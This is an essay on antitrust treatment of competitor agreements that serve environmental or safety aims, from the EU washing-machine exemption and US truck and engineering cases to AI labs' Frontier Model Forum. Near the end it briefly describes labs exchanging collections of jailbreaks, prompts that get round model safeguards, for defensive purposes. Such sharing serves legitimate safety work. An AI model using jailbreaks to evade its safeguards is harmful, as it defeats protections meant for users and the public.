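The European Commission found that the agreement was a restriction by object, the category it later used for the AdBlue talks. Some manufacturers already concentrated on the better classes, and the agreement protected them from being undercut by other signatories selling cheap class E machines. This protection was valuable because sales had stopped growing and factories had spare capacity. Buyers lost the cheapest machines. Bringing a model up to class C would add between €6.30 and €60 to the cost of making it, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price.

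The agreement therefore needed an exemption, under a provision that is now Article 101(3).

### Why the Commission exempted it

The first condition is a contribution to technical or economic progress. CECED estimated that replacing the models being phased out with better ones would save 7.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2015, compared with the 38 terawatt-hours that washing machines in the EU used in 1995. The agreement was meant to improve efficiency by 20% in four years. At the rate of improvement from 1978 to 1994, that would have taken eight years.

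Consumers also had to receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission calculated that lower electricity bills would repay the higher purchase price in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on how often people used the machine and what they paid for power. For example, a machine that costs €60 more and pays that back in 40 months saves €18 a year, or €216 over the average life of 12 years. The buyer is then €156 better off, ignoring interest.

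The Commission then put a value on cleaner air. It had CECED's estimates of how much pollution would fall by 2010 and its own figures for what a tonne of each gas costs to avoid. The last column here multiplies the two:

| Gas | Reduction, tonnes | Value per tonne, € | Total, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 3,500,000 | 41–61 | 144–214 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 17,000 | 4,000–7,000 | 68–119 |
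| Nitrous oxide | 6,000 | 3,000–5,000 | 18–30 |
| All three | | | 230–363 |

The Commission concluded that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that users would get a fair share of these benefits even if no individual buyer saved any money.

The pollution estimates may overstate the benefit. They came from the association that wanted the exemption, and they compare the new machines with the old models. If the market would have reached the same efficiency four years later anyway, much of the benefit was in reaching it sooner.

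The Commission considered three milder alternatives in deciding whether the ban was indispensable. An industry-wide efficiency target would have let each firm choose its own mix of models, but powerful retailers might have kept ordering the cheap, inefficient ones. An information campaign would have added little, since buyers already had the information they needed from the label and did not take into account the harm that pollution did to others. The third alternative, the EU's ecolabel, is awarded to the best machines and does not remove the worst from the market.

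Finally, the agreement left plenty of competition. The manufacturers still competed on price, brand and features, and each could meet the minimum in its own way with technology available to all. Outsiders could keep importing class G machines. The companies reported their sales to an independent notary, who released only totals.

The exemption ran until the agreement expired at the end of 2001. In May 2000 the Commission also cleared an agreement by about twenty makers of electric motors, which together had 80% of EU sales, to halve their sales of inefficient motors by 2003. This time it found no restriction of competition, as Agence Europe reported in *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors* (2000).

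### The EU's 2023 guidelines

In June 2023 the Commission devoted a chapter of its guidelines on cooperation between competitors to "sustainability agreements". The term covers agreements on pollution, climate change, human rights, living incomes and animal welfare. Colangelo explains in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* (2024) that firms cannot escape Article 101 simply by mentioning a sustainability aim. But if they can show that this aim is the agreement's main object, and this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authority has to examine its actual effects.

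The chapter gives the most detailed help to firms that adopt a common standard, for instance by phasing out a polluting product. The Commission considers appreciable harm to competition unlikely if the standard meets six conditions:

1. The process for choosing it is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
2. Firms that stay out have no obligation to comply with it.
3. Participants remain free to go beyond it.
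4. Participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard requires.
5. Firms that did not help to develop the standard can adopt it later, on terms that do not discriminate against them.
6. Either the standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or the participants hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

Lawyers call this a "soft safe harbour" because the Commission does not presume that an agreement outside it is illegal. The washing-machine makers, with 95% of the market, would have had to show that prices would not rise significantly. The guidelines set no threshold for a significant rise, so the makers would probably have sought an individual exemption again.

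The third condition rules out the kind of understanding that the German carmakers reached over AdBlue. Under the guidelines, an agreement to limit technical development to what the law requires is a restriction by object. An agreement on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers is also one, as is joint pressure on outsiders to stop selling products that don't comply.

The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel told the Commission during its consultation that leaving firms free to exceed an agreed standard is not enough. Colangelo reports his view that firms try to outdo one another on sustainability when they compete, but have a reason to settle on a lower standard and save money when they negotiate one together. Each firm is then legally free to exceed the standard, just as a member of a price cartel is free to cut its price, but none wants to. If the firms had been willing to do more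 on their own, they would not have needed the agreement.

This argument is a good reason to ask how fast the firms were improving before they agreed, but it is less convincing where customers can see which firms exceed the minimum and care about the difference. A washing-machine maker that reached class A could advertise its rating, and the official label confirmed it. But when buyers neither see nor value the improvement, as with lower nitrogen oxide emissions from a diesel car, all the firms can easily stop at the common minimum.

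### Whose benefits count

An agreement that fails the six conditions can still qualify under Article 101(3), but the firms must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The Commission now recognises three kinds of benefit. The first comes from using the product, such as a lower electricity bill. The second is the satisfaction some buyers get from doing less harm, which they may be willing to pay for. A customer might choose a washing liquid because it pollutes the water less, even if it cleans no better. The third, which the guidelines call collective benefits, reaches a wider section of society whether or not buyers care about it.

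Collective benefits count only as far as they reach the people who buy the product. The firms must provide evidence of the benefits, identify who receives them, and show that the buyers belong to that group or substantially overlap with it. They must also show that the buyers' share of the benefits outweighs the harm they suffer. In *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* (2023), reposted by EuPC, the Commission attributes this to the EU's Court of Justice, which has consistently required an assessment of how an agreement affects consumers in the market concerned.

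Suppose boiler makers agree to use a cleaner burner that adds €20 to the price of each of 10 million boilers, so buyers pay €200 million more. The cleaner air is worth €1 billion, spread evenly over 100 million people, including the 10 million buyers. That is five times what the agreement costs, but the buyers' share is only €100 million, so the agreement fails. If the burner also saves each buyer €15 in gas, the buyers' benefits total €250 million and the agreement passes.

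By this test, the Commission was too quick to say in the washing-machine decision that benefits to society would have been enough on their own. With benefits seven times the extra cost and spread evenly, buyers would have recovered that cost only if they made up at least a seventh of the people who benefited. They probably did, at least over the years it takes to replace every machine, since between 77% and 96% of households owned one, depending on the country. The test would be much harder to meet for a luxury product whose pollution falls mostly on people who can't afford it.

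Some countries are more generous than the Commission. According to Colangelo, Britain's competition authority counts the benefits of a climate agreement to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. A 2021 Austrian law treats consumers as receiving a fair share if the benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The Dutch authority had proposed counting benefits to people other than users, but moved closer to the Commission's position in October 2023. Galli and Santoni (2026) found that six EU countries and Britain still differ on how to treat benefits to society as a whole.

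### How a detergent initiative became a cartel

The guidelines would accept, for example, an agreement between makers of breakfast cereal to stop using oversized boxes, which lowers their packaging costs and slightly reduces their prices. Europe's leading producers of washing powder started with a similar project but were eventually fined €315.2 million.

In the early 2000s, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever worked through their trade association to make detergents less harmful to the environment. The trade magazine Happi reports that the project aimed to reduce the weight of the powders and the waste from boxes and bags. Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner at the time, said the three companies also agreed to protect their market shares, then not to lower prices when they made the packs smaller, and later to raise prices.

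A change of pack gives competitors an unusual opportunity to fix prices. Suppose a €9 box of powder is enough for 30 washes, and a new, more concentrated powder does as many from a smaller box that costs €1 less to make and transport. Every producer has to set a new price at about the same time. If one of them drops to €8, the others will probably have to follow, and customers will get the saving, but if all of them agree to stay at €9, the producers will keep it. Shoppers may not notice, because they can't easily compare the new box with the old one.

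The cartel ran from January 2002 to March 2005 in eight countries. Henkel reported it in 2008 and paid no fine, while Procter & Gamble was fined €211.2 million and Unilever €104 million. In its press release, the Commission did not criticise the environmental project. It said the aim "did not require them to coordinate prices" and that the companies had done so at their own risk.

Germany's competition authority has drawn a similar line between social initiatives that interfere with prices and those that don't. Colangelo recounts that it accepted retailers' voluntary commitment to promote living wages on banana plantations, under which they exchanged no information on purchase prices or margins and set no minimum price. It rejected a plan to help dairy farmers pay for changes in agriculture because the plan relied on a compulsory surcharge on milk.

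The detergents case supports the fear Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the FTC, expressed in a 2024 speech that competitors allowed to collude on environmental matters would collude on other matters too. The case is a reason to supervise such talks closely but hardly a reason to forbid them, since the three companies could have made smaller boxes without discussing prices.

### Four carmakers and California

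The US federal government has twice investigated firms that promised California cleaner vehicles. In July 2019, BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen reached a framework agreement with the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, to reduce the average fuel consumption of their new cars by 2026. The Trump administration was then preparing to relax the federal rules, so the companies were committing to more than federal law would soon require.

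The Justice Department opened an investigation that year. According to Colangelo, it was concerned that the agreement might raise prices by limiting the range of cars available in California. It closed the case in February 2020 without bringing charges.

An agreement between the four carmakers would have been hard to prove if each had dealt only with the state, because each could have accepted the same offer for its own reasons. If each had accepted only on the understanding that the others would too, they would have been more like the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, who all accepted the same cinema manager's demands. In August 2020 California signed a separate agreement with each company, which made it easier to argue that each had decided independently.

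Ford and Honda said they would cooperate with the inquiry. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused the administration of trying to bully the car companies. President Trump had attacked the deal on Twitter in August 2019. John Elias, a career lawyer in the Department's antitrust division, told a House committee in June 2020 that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after Trump's attack. The head of the division, Makan Delrahim, had defended the inquiry by arguing that a popular aim does not excuse collusion. He was right about American law, but his argument doesn't explain why the Department suspected collusion.

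### The Clean Truck Partnership

The second inquiry concerned a much more explicit agreement. Between 2020 and 2023, CARB issued three sets of rules for medium and heavy trucks. Two required manufacturers to sell and promote a growing share of zero-emission trucks, and the third set strict emission limits for engines that burn fuel. California needed waivers from the federal environmental regulator to enforce the rules.

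On 6 July 2023, CARB signed the Clean Truck Partnership with Daimler Truck, International Motors (formerly Navistar), PACCAR, Volvo and their trade association. The four companies sell about 99% of heavy trucks in the United States. They promised to follow California's rules "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or CARB's authority. In return, California granted some modifications to the rules.

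Congress passed resolutions overturning the waivers, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025. California could no longer enforce its rules, but the companies had apparently agreed to obey them anyway.

Two months later the FTC ended its investigation. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) describes the partnership as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. It concedes that antitrust law generally leaves alone what a state itself commands, and what companies jointly ask a government to do, but gives three reasons why the partnership might not qualify:

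- All the leading competitors had signed a single document, so one truck maker might try to enforce it against another.
- The companies had promised to comply even if the state had no power to make them. FTC staff called this the "Dead Hand Provision".
- The contract gave California's voters and legislature no obvious way to change its terms if trucks became too expensive.

The second objection is the strongest. The partnership added little to what the companies already had to do while the state's rules were in force, but without those rules it was only a promise by nearly the whole industry to sell fewer diesel trucks. The FTC took no position on whether the loss of the waivers had triggered the provision.

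The first objection is that one manufacturer might try to enforce the agreement against another. The companies said none had ever tried, and the FTC accepted that an attempt might fail, but it argued that even the possibility could discourage a manufacturer from competing freely. That is plausible, because if Volvo could sue PACCAR for selling too many diesels, Volvo would have less reason to fear that PACCAR would gain from breaking the agreement. The third objection is more about democracy than competition, and the FTC admitted that California could in theory fix the problem.

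The truck makers sued California on 11 August 2025, the day before the FTC's announcement, to have the partnership declared unenforceable. In letters to the FTC, summarised in Nelson Mullins' *FTC Closes Antitrust Investigation Into Pact Between Truck OEMs and California Regulators* (2025), they declared that the partnership no longer bound them and that they would each sell trucks independently. California disagreed and sued them for breach of contract in October.

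The manufacturers also promised the FTC never to sign another agreement with a state if it fixes output or emissions and lets competitors enforce it against one another, or if it would remain in force after the state lost its authority. A truck maker could apparently still sign its own agreement with California if only the state could enforce it and it lapsed when the state lost its power to regulate. The carmakers' separate agreements of 2020 come close to meeting the first of these conditions.

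The FTC closed the case without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, and expressly refused to say that no violation had occurred. In *The Trump Administration Dismantles California's "Clean Truck Partnership"* (2026), the law firm Mintz nevertheless attributes the partnership's dismantling to the use of antitrust law.

### Politics and the direction of an agreement

The suspicion of political motives in the truck case rests partly on what the FTC's own leaders wrote. Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, said that the companies' commitments "advance President Trump's mission to unleash American energy dominance". They called most environmental and social commitments by business a cover for higher profits. They also counted the case as the agency's second victory that month over collusion for environmental or social purposes. The first was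 a ruling that allowed Texas and other states to pursue large asset managers for allegedly colluding to reduce coal production.

An antitrust agency can object to an output restriction without having a view on energy dominance. Both inquiries took place under the same president and involved companies that had sided with California against his policy. But Ferguson had opposed special treatment for environmental agreements before he became chairman, and an agreement covering 99% of a market would worry most enforcers. Even if the agency chose this case for political reasons, its objections could still be valid.

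The trucks also differed from the washing machines in price and performance. A class C machine cost at most about an eighth more to buy than the model it replaced, did the same job and soon paid for itself. Ferguson and colleagues cite a trucking association's estimate that a large battery-electric truck costs about $400,000, against $180,000 for a diesel, and note that it can't travel long distances without recharging. A haulier who can no longer buy a diesel truck may therefore lose much more than a household that can no longer buy a class E washing machine. Even the European Commission might have struggled to show that truck buyers received a fair share of the benefits.

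European law allows for that calculation. Unlike the AdBlue understanding, an agreement to do better than the law requires may be acceptable if the firms stay free to go further and their customers are no worse off. Exceeding legal requirements doesn't guarantee approval, however. The washing-machine makers still needed an exemption, and the detergent producers were fined for the restrictions on competition they added to their agreement.

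An American court would judge the same agreement differently. It might count the savings on electricity as an improvement in the product, and so as a benefit to competition, but it would probably not count the cleaner air, however large its value. If it saw the withdrawal of classes D to G as a plain restriction of output, it might apply the per se rule and consider neither benefit. No court ruled on that question in the carmakers' case, and the FTC settled for promises from the truck makers, so American firms that want to exceed a federal standard together still have no decision to rely on.

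## Whether a safety purpose can justify a restraint

The truck makers never had to defend their partnership with California in court. A society of American engineers did have to defend an agreement that it justified by public safety, and in 1978 it lost without any court deciding whether it was right about the danger. Almost any industry with a hazardous product could make the same argument:

1. Competition pushes each firm to sell something more dangerous than it would otherwise choose to sell.
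2. If the firms agree not to compete in that respect, the danger will fall.
3. The gain in safety is worth more than whatever customers lose.
4. The agreement is therefore reasonable.

Suppose the burner that leaks carbon monoxide saves each buyer €100, but the gas seeps into neighbouring flats and does an average of €300 of harm per burner sold. If Alder alone withdraws it, buyers will get it from Birch and the neighbours will be no safer. If both withdraw it, each buyer loses the €100 saving and the neighbours avoid an average of €300 of harm per burner.

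An American judge could accept all of this and still rule against the firms, because the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition, so the fourth step does not follow. The judge would count the buyers' €100 against the agreement and disregard the neighbours' €300.

### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted a rule against competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by background and reputation, and could discuss the fee only afterwards. If the talks failed, the client could approach another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on comparing prices first had to withdraw. The society did not set fees or tell its members how to calculate them.

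When the government sued in 1972, the society replied that bidding would lower fees, that engineers would then save effort by specifying inefficient structures, and that giving work to the lowest bidder would endanger the public. The point about inefficiency is plausible, because fees made up only about 5% of construction costs, while the engineers' work directly determined 50% to 80% of them. On a $10 million building, a client who bargained a $500,000 fee down by a fifth would save $100,000, but a hurried design that added 2% to the building's cost would add $200,000.

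In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that the society's ban on competitive bidding was illegal. The trial court had made no finding on whether such bidding had ever led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to.

The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that the ban could serve its purpose only by keeping fees up, so the society came close to admitting the harm in its own defence. The Court also said that Congress, in passing the Act, had decided that competition generally makes goods and services better, including safer, as well as cheaper. It accepted that there might be exceptions but said that judges could not inquire into them.

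The Court also worried about how far such a defence would reach. Badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so a safety exception would cover much of the economy. An industry that considers itself unsuited to competition has to persuade Congress to treat it differently, as Congress has done for farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

Under the ruling, an engineer acting alone may still refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job, and a client may still ignore price. Congress has told federal agencies to hire engineers in roughly the way the society preferred. The engineers went wrong by deciding together, on behalf of every client, to ignore price.

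The society argued that its ban was only a rule about timing, since clients could still bargain once they had picked an engineer. The Court replied that bargaining with one engineer is no substitute for competition among several. The society's own exceptions also weakened its case. Until 1968 it let members bid for work abroad where local law or practice required it, although bad engineering is as dangerous abroad as it is at home.

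Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. Blackmun saw no need to decide whether a profession could ever rely on benefits other than competition, because the ban was far too broad. It stopped a client from consulting several engineers even after giving each of them full details of the project. If the rule had only required engineers to study a project before bidding, the justices would have had to answer the question Blackmun left open.

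### Dentists' X-rays and college sport

The Court applied the same reasoning to dentists in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted in order to check whether treatment was necessary. They argued that X-rays alone are a poor guide to treatment, and that insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for care patients needed.

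The justices unanimously upheld the FTC's case against the dentists. They saw the defence as a claim that customers will make dangerous choices if they get the information they want, which is a version of the engineers' argument. They also found that the dentists had not shown any such danger. The decision matters outside medicine because the dentists had only withheld information that helped others judge their work, and had not fixed a price or limited the number of fillings.

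In *Alston*, the NCAA asked for gentler antitrust treatment because college sport serves educational aims, and the Court told it to take that argument to Congress. The case left open whether a benefit in one market can justify harm in another, which is important for safety agreements. The pay caps hurt athletes, while the claimed benefit went to fans. Some outside parties wanted the Court to disregard benefits outside the harmed market, but the Court declined to decide because the athletes had not raised the point.

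Even a generous answer to that question would not help Alder and Birch much. The neighbours in the example are not buying or selling anything, so they could not receive a competitive benefit in any market.

### Justifications that a court may accept

Firms with a safety purpose have a better chance of defending an agreement if they can show that it supports a useful project or improves what customers can buy. The oldest way to do this is to show that the agreement is an ancillary restraint. The Supreme Court traced the idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711 in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with its buyer for a limited time and within a limited area. Without that promise, few people would have paid much for the bakery, because its customers might have followed the seller to a new shop nearby.

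If Alder and Birch ran a joint laboratory to develop a leak test, a promise not to copy each other's confidential designs would be ancillary. A promise to keep their existing burners off the market would be harder to defend, because a laboratory can usually test some burners while others are on sale. The firms would have to show that sales interfere with the testing, not merely that sales are dangerous.

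In the engineers' case the Court noted that judges had upheld some marketing restraints meant to protect the public from a dangerous product, if they were ancillary and had no anticompetitive effect. It cited *Tripoli Co. v. Wella Corp.* (1970), in which Wella, a maker of hair products, had stopped a wholesaler from selling its professional lines to the public. That case is of limited use to competitors, because Wella was deciding how to sell its own products.

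An agreement can also help buyers by giving them better information. The California Dental Association restricted how its members advertised discounts and the quality of their work. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that a quick look was not enough to condemn these rules, because patients find dentists' claims hard to check and the rules might have reduced misleading advertising. The association eventually won. Unlike the Indiana dentists, who had withheld useful information from people who asked for it, the Californians could at least argue that they were removing bad information.

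In other cases the product could not exist without the restraint. Broadcasters bought a blanket licence that let them play any of a vast number of songs for one fee. Composers who sell their rights this way jointly set a price. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Court nevertheless declined to apply the per se rule, because no composer could offer such a licence alone.

A social aim can sometimes count as a benefit to competition if the firms describe it carefully. In the 1980s the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to compare what they would offer each one. The Justice Department sued, and only MIT went to trial. It lost, but in 1993 an appeals court told the trial court to reconsider MIT's claim that the agreement let more poor students choose an expensive university. The appeals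 court could count that as wider consumer choice, so it did not have to decide whether equal opportunity justified a restraint. The parties settled before the trial court ruled on the claim.

These justifications suit dangers that fall on the buyer. Alder and Birch could put a common safety mark on burners that pass a leak test, and each could still sell burners without it. Buyers who feared for their own families would look for the mark, but if only the neighbours were at risk, buyers might well choose a cheaper burner without it.

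### Safety standards written by competitors

A safety mark is useful only if whoever awards it judges products honestly. The Supreme Court has accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested firms from biasing the result. Two of its cases show how competitors can abuse the process.

A low-water cutoff stops the fuel supply to a boiler before the boiler runs dry and possibly explodes. In the early 1970s a small company, Hydrolevel, began to take business from the leading maker, McDonnell & Miller, with a cutoff that included a time delay. An executive of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped draft a letter asking the committee about time delays, and the committee's chairman sent a reply suggesting that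 such a device would be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society had gained nothing from their actions.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned pipes that carry electrical wiring through buildings. A fire-safety association's committee had recommended allowing plastic pipes in the association's electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe objected that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

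The steel makers had technically followed the association's rules, and their fears about fumes may have been sincere. A jury still found against them and put the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million before trebling. Competitors may generally lobby a government together, but the Supreme Court did not extend the same protection to the steel makers for packing a private meeting with their own voters. If they had convinced the association's experts that plastic was dangerous, its exclusion would have been much easier to defend.

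### Texas v. BlackRock

The main current American test of these ideas is a lawsuit that Texas and ten other states filed in November 2024 against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers. The states alleged that the firms used their shares in coal companies to push down production in the name of the climate. They relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers the purchase and use of shares to reduce competition.

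The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) gives the figures behind the complaint. Together the three firms owned about 25% to 34% of each of seven coal companies, and smaller stakes in two more. The states alleged that between 2019 and 2022 the companies' output fell by 18–19% while the market price of coal rose by 21–25%. On those numbers, the companies' revenue would have stayed roughly the same while they mined less coal, which would normally increase profits. In one of the two markets, privately held producers raised their output when the price went up.

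On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the antitrust claims proceed. He opened his order by stating that antitrust law does not yield to "the prevailing social policy of the day", citing *Alston*. But he did not have to rule on a climate defence, because the firms denied that there was any agreement.

The firms had also joined investor groups whose members promised to use their shares to reduce emissions, and BlackRock and Vanguard had joined one group on the same day. Kernodle treated the firms' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they might have acted together. The firms compared the groups to an ordinary trade association, but MLex reports that this did not persuade him, given what members had to promise. If firms announce a common safety goal, a plaintiff may therefore use it as evidence of an agreement.

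The ruling is still a weak precedent, because at this stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. According to ESG Today, Kernodle acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and that the circumstantial evidence was "a close call". The environmental lawyer Victor Flatt says the decision does not prove wrongdoing but is a reason for caution about joint efforts to cut emissions (*Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case*, Case Western Reserve University, 2025).

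BlackRock argues, in Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, that production fell because power stations wanted less coal. Lower demand would explain the lower output but not, on its own, the higher price. The rise in natural gas prices in 2021 and 2022 might explain the price, since some power companies can switch between the two fuels. The states will have to separate these causes if the case goes to trial.

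Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting to breaking the law. Under the terms described in Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, for five years Vanguard will not urge any company to reduce its carbon emissions and will stay out of organisations that require climate commitments from their members. State Street, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026), called the lawsuit "baseless".

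BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, and in March 2026 they asked the judge to throw out claims based on what people paid for electricity, arguing that too many other companies and markets stand between a coal mine and a household bill. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska wanted damages for these indirect buyers (MLex, *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation*, 2026). The two firms answered in May.

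A case can fail if the link between the conduct and the loss is too indirect. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) describes a suit with the opposite politics, which was dismissed in September 2026. Michigan had accused oil companies of colluding to delay clean energy, but the court was not convinced that the alleged collusion had directly caused consumers to overpay.

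A change of government could also affect the coal case. *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the incoming Texas attorney general, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of his predecessor Ken Paxton's lawsuits. The other states could try to continue without Texas.

### The European exception for public aims

European judges have been more willing to consider an agreement's public purpose. The Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, because an accountant may have to report what a lawyer must keep secret. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the ban limited competition but held that it did not infringe what is now Article 101(1), because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The Court later applied the same approach to anti-doping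 rules in sport.

Under *Wouters*, a rule must pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. An Italian case from 2014 shows how demanding this test can be. A body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum prices for road haulage, supposedly to stop hauliers from saving money by neglecting safety. This argument was very close to the American engineers' and also failed, but for a different reason. The European judges were willing to consider road safety, but they rejected the minimum prices because limits on driving hours and checks on vehicles would protect the public better with less harm to competition.

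In December 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed the *Wouters* exception in three judgments about sport, including one on the proposed European Super League in football, so that it no longer applies to restrictions by object. A month later the Court refused to apply it to minimum fees for Bulgarian lawyers. An understanding like the one over AdBlue would therefore have to qualify for exemption under Article 101(3).

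### Coal plants and chickens

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, has tried to calculate whether a restraint's public benefits outweigh its cost to consumers, which American courts refuse to do. In 2013 Dutch energy producers wanted to close five coal-fired power stations from the 1980s as part of a national energy agreement. The ACM estimated that the closures would remove about 10% of the country's generating capacity and cost electricity users about €75 million a year. It valued the reduction in nitrogen oxides, sulphur dioxide and fine particles at about €30 million a year, and advised that the plan would probably break the law.

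The ACM counted the reduction in carbon dioxide as zero. The EU caps total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and lets companies trade allowances to emit, so other companies could have used the allowances that the closed plants no longer needed. The European Commission had given the washing-machine makers credit for reducing carbon dioxide, but its decision came before this market existed. If the producers had also promised to cancel the spare allowances, the benefits and the cost would both have been larger. The government later closed the plants by regulation.

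The second plan, known as the "Chicken of Tomorrow", concerned animal welfare. Dutch supermarkets, farmers and meat processors agreed to replace ordinary supermarket chicken by 2020 with birds that grew more slowly and had a little more space. A survey for the ACM found that shoppers would pay an extra €0.82 per kilogram for these improvements, but the ACM expected the changes to cost €1.46. It objected to the plan in January 2015.

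This method measures how much shoppers value the chickens' welfare, not how much it matters to the chickens. A shopper who has never thought about how chickens live will put a low value on improving it. The chickens still did not fare badly after the agreement was rejected. Under pressure from campaigners, supermarkets each introduced their own welfare standards, and in 2020 the ACM found that these often went further than the agreement would have. This supports the idea that competition can improve a product when shoppers can see the difference. Competition could not improve the coal plants in the same way, because customers can't tell which power station supplied their electricity.

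### Should harm to outsiders count?

Some scholars think competition law should give more weight to people outside the market. Simon Holmes, a British competition judge, argued in 2020 that the EU treaties already allow this, because they require every EU policy to take account of environmental protection. On this view, a test that leaves out the neighbours in the burner example doesn't measure whether the agreement is good for society.

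Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, makes a more cautious case about artificial intelligence, where companies have discussed a joint slowdown. He thinks *Professional Engineers* would be a serious obstacle, but that a court might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. Those people cannot weigh price against reputation for themselves, as the engineers' clients could.

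Opponents doubt that judges can weigh safety benefits against lost competition. In a 1963 merger case, the Supreme Court said that weighing social gains against lost competition was "beyond the ordinary limits of judicial competence". Accident cases weaken this objection, because judges in them regularly decide whether a precaution to protect a stranger was worth its cost. But a company usually pays for its precautions, whereas companies that agree to restrict competition may profit from doing so.

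That profit gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. In the burner example, the firms probably know more than anyone else about the leaks. If the true harm to the neighbours is €50 rather than €300, the agreement costs buyers twice what it saves the neighbours, and a boiler buyer who sues may have no way to prove it. The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel's objection to sustainability agreements applies here too, since firms that negotiate a safety level together have a reason to choose a cheap one.

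The case for counting harm to outsiders is therefore strongest when someone other than the firms can measure it and no other law deals with it. If the neighbours could sue for their €300, each firm would have a reason to withdraw the burner on its own. A regulator could also ban the burner for both firms. Where neither remedy works, refusing to count the harm means accepting it until Congress acts. Felstead points out that a company's lawyers also have to consider that testing the argument in court would risk years of litigation and treble damages.

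## AI labs' shared testing, information and safety standards

Rival AI developers cooperate on safety without promising to slow down. They warn one another about weaknesses in their models, two of them have tested each other's products, and six signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls in September 2026. Most of this cooperation is easier to defend than the engineers' ban on bidding, because it doesn't require anyone to keep a product off the market. The legal risk comes mainly from what the companies learn about one another's plans and from the standards they may set for everyone else.

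### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic (the company behind Claude), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones at any given time. In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

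- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information shared under their agreement only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, fixing weaknesses and detecting misuse. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improve safety protocols and develop test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

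The published terms don't limit what a member can sell or how safe it can make its models. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI can fix its own model sooner and its customers get a better product. A court could count that as a benefit to competition.

The Justice Department's view of information exchange still matters to the Forum's members. In its 2026 court filings about turkey and potato producers, the Department argued that an exchange can violate Section 1 even without an agreement on prices. According to Arnold & Porter, it also rejected any special presumption that an exchange is reasonable, and argued that competitors may be acting together if they share information expecting the others to do the same. The Forum's members signed an agreement, so they would struggle to deny that they act together. A case against them would therefore depend on whether the sharing harmed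 competition.

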